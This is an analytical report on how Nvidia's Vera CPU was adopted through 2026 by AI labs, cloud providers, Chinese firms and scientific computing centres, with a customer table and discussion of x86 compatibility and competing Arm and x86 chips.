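In May 2026 Buck hand-delivered Vera servers to Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Oracle. Nvidia (2026) published photographs and quotes from the visits, and in August it added a similar delivery to AWS. A handful of machines provides publicity and a chance for engineers to run tests, so what each company did afterward is more useful for understanding deployment.

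| Company or center | Latest known stage | Date | Work | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Rents out Vera | October | Agent tools, code testing, data retrieval | Plans "hundreds of thousands" of chips |
| OpenAI | Bringing Vera into production | October | Not specified | Not given |
| Meta | Committed to expanding its use of Vera | October | Not specified | Not given |
| SpaceXAI | Says it will deploy Vera | August | Agent tools, code, data processing, simulation | Not given |
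| AWS | Rents out Vera with Rubin GPUs | December | Training, running models, agents | Not given |
| Anthropic | Evaluation | May | Agents | Not given |
| Chinese cloud companies | Trials outside China | June | Not specified | More than 300 servers |
| DKRZ (Germany) | Has chosen Vera for a future machine | November | Climate simulation | Not given |

SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, moved most clearly from testing to buying. In May it was evaluating Vera for reinforcement learning and simulations used in training. On August 24, Nvidia (2026) announced that SpaceXAI "will deploy" Vera. Mike Nicolls, SpaceXAI's president, said the chip had the performance and memory bandwidth for "enormous amounts of orchestration, code and data processing" while GPUs did other work.

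That is almost exactly Nvidia's argument for CPUs, and it comes from a customer that had been able to test the chip for three months. But the release contains no quantity, delivery date or test results. Its forward-looking statements include the deployment, which was therefore still a plan in August.

OpenAI's case is harder to interpret because it uses Vera in two ways. The Next Web reported in July that OpenAI would adopt the Vera Rubin platform at scale in the third quarter. In that platform's racks, Vera is only the host CPU. Tom's Hardware saw a Vera Rubin rack running work for OpenAI in July, though the rack was at Nvidia's headquarters.

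In October, 24/7 Wall St. reported that OpenAI was "now bringing Vera CPUs into production". The report summarized an announcement by Nvidia and Oracle about standalone Vera servers and GPU racks. It doesn't specify which of these OpenAI was using, or how far the work had progressed. OpenAI probably uses Vera, but its need for CPUs beyond those in GPU racks is unknown.

Anthropic's position seems to have changed least. In May, when Anthropic was evaluating Vera, its head of compute, James Bradbury, called the chip "a promising part of the ecosystem." When Nvidia revised its post in August, it added news about AWS but nothing about an order from Anthropic.

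In March, Nvidia also named Cursor, which makes a coding tool, as "adopting" Vera for its coding agents. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said he expected better throughput and efficiency. Cursor's agents spend much of their time running tools, so a before-and-after measurement from the company would be more useful than most statements from larger customers.

### Oracle and the other clouds

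Cloud companies matter more than most buyers because thousands of other companies rent servers from them. Oracle said in May that it planned to deploy "hundreds of thousands" of Vera CPUs, beginning in 2026. On October 27 it made Vera CPUs generally available, so any customer could rent them. Roach confirmed that the release included standalone Vera and described it as a win for Nvidia at a major hyperscaler.

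According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA и Oracle расширят инфраструктуру OCI на базе Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), Oracle expects customers to use the Vera servers for the work an agent does between calls to the model, such as connecting to outside tools, testing code, or searching for data. Customers can rent CPU and GPU capacity separately, so they don't have to pay for idle GPUs when their agents need more CPU capacity to run tools.

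General availability means that Oracle will sell the product, but it doesn't show how many servers Oracle has installed or how busy they are. Oracle's plan for hundreds of thousands of chips may also include chips in GPU racks. A cluster of 100,000 Rubin GPUs built from NVL72 racks contains 50,000 Vera chips, so four such clusters would use 200,000 without any standalone servers.

AWS has moved more slowly with standalone Vera. It received its first server in August, when it and Nvidia also announced that they were working to bring Vera-based infrastructure to AWS. On December 1, Buck (2026) announced in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* that AWS customers could rent Vera Rubin systems, including NVL72 racks. These systems combine Vera with GPUs. Buck also wrote that the companies would deepen their collaboration on CPUs, a much less specific plan than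 the one for 2 million more GPUs in 2027 and 2028.

AWS has reason to be cautious, since customers who rent standalone Vera servers might otherwise have rented servers with its own Graviton chips. Google and Microsoft also have their own Arm server chips, Axion and Cobalt. Nvidia's March list of eleven cloud providers that planned to deploy Vera included Oracle, CoreWeave, Cloudflare and Alibaba, but not AWS, Google or Microsoft. Google and Microsoft do buy Vera as part of GPU systems. The Next Web named both among the companies receiving Vera Rubin in July.

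In *Nvidia's Vera targets AI server growth, with CSP adoption the key test*, published in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, Liang (2026) argued that Nvidia needs cloud providers to adopt Vera at scale to challenge Intel and AMD in servers. Oracle's launch three months later was progress toward that. However, Oracle has no established Arm chip of its own to protect, so its decision is weak evidence of what Amazon, Google or Microsoft will do.

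### Trials in China

By June, Chinese cloud companies were testing more than 300 Vera servers outside China, according to reports cited in *Nvidia preps to sell its Vera CPUs into China* (James, 2026). Nvidia was encouraging customers in China to place orders, with shipments possible from August. Alibaba and ByteDance were already on Nvidia's March list of companies planning to use Vera.

At two chips per server, 300 servers contain 600 chips, which is enough for a serious trial by several companies but tiny for a cloud business. Companies invited to order may not have bought any, and neither the June report nor the March list shows that a Chinese company has put Vera into regular service.

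Any sales of Vera in China would be unusually informative. Nvidia's GPU sales there were frozen when James wrote, so customers would have been choosing Vera mainly for its own performance rather than receiving it inside a GPU rack. Some might still be buying it for databases, as Meta did with Grace.

### Climate and other scientific computing

Nvidia said on November 16, when it announced its scientific rack, that the German Climate Computing Center (DKRZ) has chosen Vera for HLRE-5, its next supercomputer. The rack's 192 chips share about 300 terabytes of memory and have a combined peak memory bandwidth of more than 200 terabytes a second. Climate models move large amounts of data through memory, and memory bandwidth was Vera's main strength in outside tests.

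Server makers will start shipping these racks in early 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Takes Aim at x86 in Scientific Computing* (2026). DKRZ's choice therefore shows firm interest, but the system is not yet in use. The same article calls Vera the first standalone CPU "attack" on x86 in scientific computing, but research centers were already running Grace.

TACC tested Vera on six scientific applications before March and reported good early results. It planned to add Vera servers to its Horizon system later in 2026 for researchers whose programs run on CPUs. Los Alamos, the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany, and the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California also planned to use Vera. Nvidia began this line of business with Grace, and most of these customers would have needed new CPUs even if AI agents didn't exist.

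### Software written for x86

An Arm processor can't directly run a program compiled for x86. The owner has to recompile it for Arm, get an Arm version from the supplier, or run it through translation software, which usually makes it slower. Python programs often need no changes, but many rely on compiled libraries that need Arm versions. A company with hundreds of programs also has to test them all, and a single supplier without an Arm version can delay the move.

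Converting software to Arm is a smaller problem for Meta, which controls most of its own software and can spread the cost over many servers. It may be a larger problem for a company that sells coding agents. An agent has to test a customer's program in an environment similar to the one where the program will run, so if the customer uses x86 servers, an Arm sandbox may not run the program or may miss errors. The company would then need some x86 servers no matter how fast Vera is.

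Oracle is Vera's most important cloud customer, but it still wants an x86 option for customers who can't easily switch. ServerNews reports that Oracle plans to offer a smaller system with eight Rubin GPUs and two 64-core Intel Xeon 6 processors as hosts, partly to stay compatible with x86 applications. Nvidia had introduced a design in March that uses Vera as the host for the same group of eight GPUs.

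Businesses outside the technology industry may be even slower to adopt Nvidia's CPUs. In December, C.R. Howdyshell, chief executive of the Nvidia reseller Advizex, said that many of his customers are new to Arm and comfortable with x86. He expected Vera to be "a heavier lift initially" because most of them set technical standards and stick to them (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers*). This is one reseller's opinion, but his doubts are more credible because his company would profit from selling Vera.

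Howdyshell also thought that performance, value for money and availability could win over some customers, mainly those who like to be early adopters.

### How Nvidia answers these doubts

For businesses, Nvidia is putting Vera in ordinary servers from companies they already buy from. On December 1 it announced Vera RTX Pro, a line of air-cooled servers with two or eight GPUs each. Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and others expect to sell them in the first half of 2027. The servers need much less power than an NVL72 rack and fit in standard cabinets. Because they contain GPUs, they won't add to the number of standalone CPU servers.

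Nvidia advertised these servers as up to 200 times as fast as x86 servers without GPUs on some programs. Nvidia's software runs those programs on GPUs, so the comparison mostly measures the GPUs and gives no reason to prefer Vera. Martin points out that Nvidia didn't compare the new servers with its existing RTX Pro models, which have the same type of GPU and an Intel or AMD processor. That comparison would show what a customer gains by switching to Arm.

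In June, HPE announced a Vera server, the ProLiant DL394, as part of a packaged AI system for businesses. In *HPE's Big Nvidia Vera CPU Bet* (Burke, 2026), HPE vice president John Carter said he liked that Nvidia had "stayed super specific" about the workloads it wanted. A customer can keep its x86 servers for old software and add Vera only for agents or databases. This is a good answer to the compatibility problem, but it limits how much of the server market Nvidia can win.

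HPE's server was due in the fall. Martin wrote in December that Vera had so far been available only in Nvidia's rack-scale systems, so either HPE was late or he overlooked its server. Burke also reported in June that Nvidia was promising enough supply, but by November demand for its CPUs far exceeded what it could deliver, according to the summary of its earnings call. A shortage could slow adoption even among customers who have decided to buy.

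Buck argued to Tom's Hardware in July that Intel and others would have to give up some performance on older types of work to get an on-chip network like Vera's. He is probably right about any single chip, but Intel and AMD sell many models, so they could design one for agents and keep the others for existing customers.

### What AMD, Intel, Amazon and Arm offer

AMD offers the widest choice to customers who want to run agents without changing their software. Its x86 range includes chips with fewer, faster cores and chips with far more cores than Vera. AMD also sells GPUs, so, like Nvidia, it can sell CPUs and GPUs together to a large buyer such as Meta.

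Intel's main advantage is that its Xeon processors already run most companies' software and Nvidia supports them as hosts for its GPUs, so customers can buy Nvidia's latest GPUs without moving to Arm. Intel's weakness in 2026 was the limited manufacturing capacity that xpu.pub described, which gave even buyers who preferred Xeons a reason to consider Grace.

Amazon's Graviton is the most established alternative for customers willing to use Arm. The latest version, Graviton5, has 192 cores, more than twice as many as Vera. Amazon says it performs up to 25 percent better than the previous version, with delays in communication between cores up to a third shorter. Customers normally rent Graviton through AWS, which suits companies that already use Amazon's cloud but not those that want servers in their own buildings.

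Arm, which licensed the core design used in Grace, now also competes with Nvidia. It has introduced its own data center processor, the AGI CPU, and expected wider availability in the second half of 2026. Arm says more than 50 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, support its move into making chips. The AGI CPU could take sales from Vera, but it would also give software suppliers more reason to release Arm versions of their programs, many of which Vera could run.
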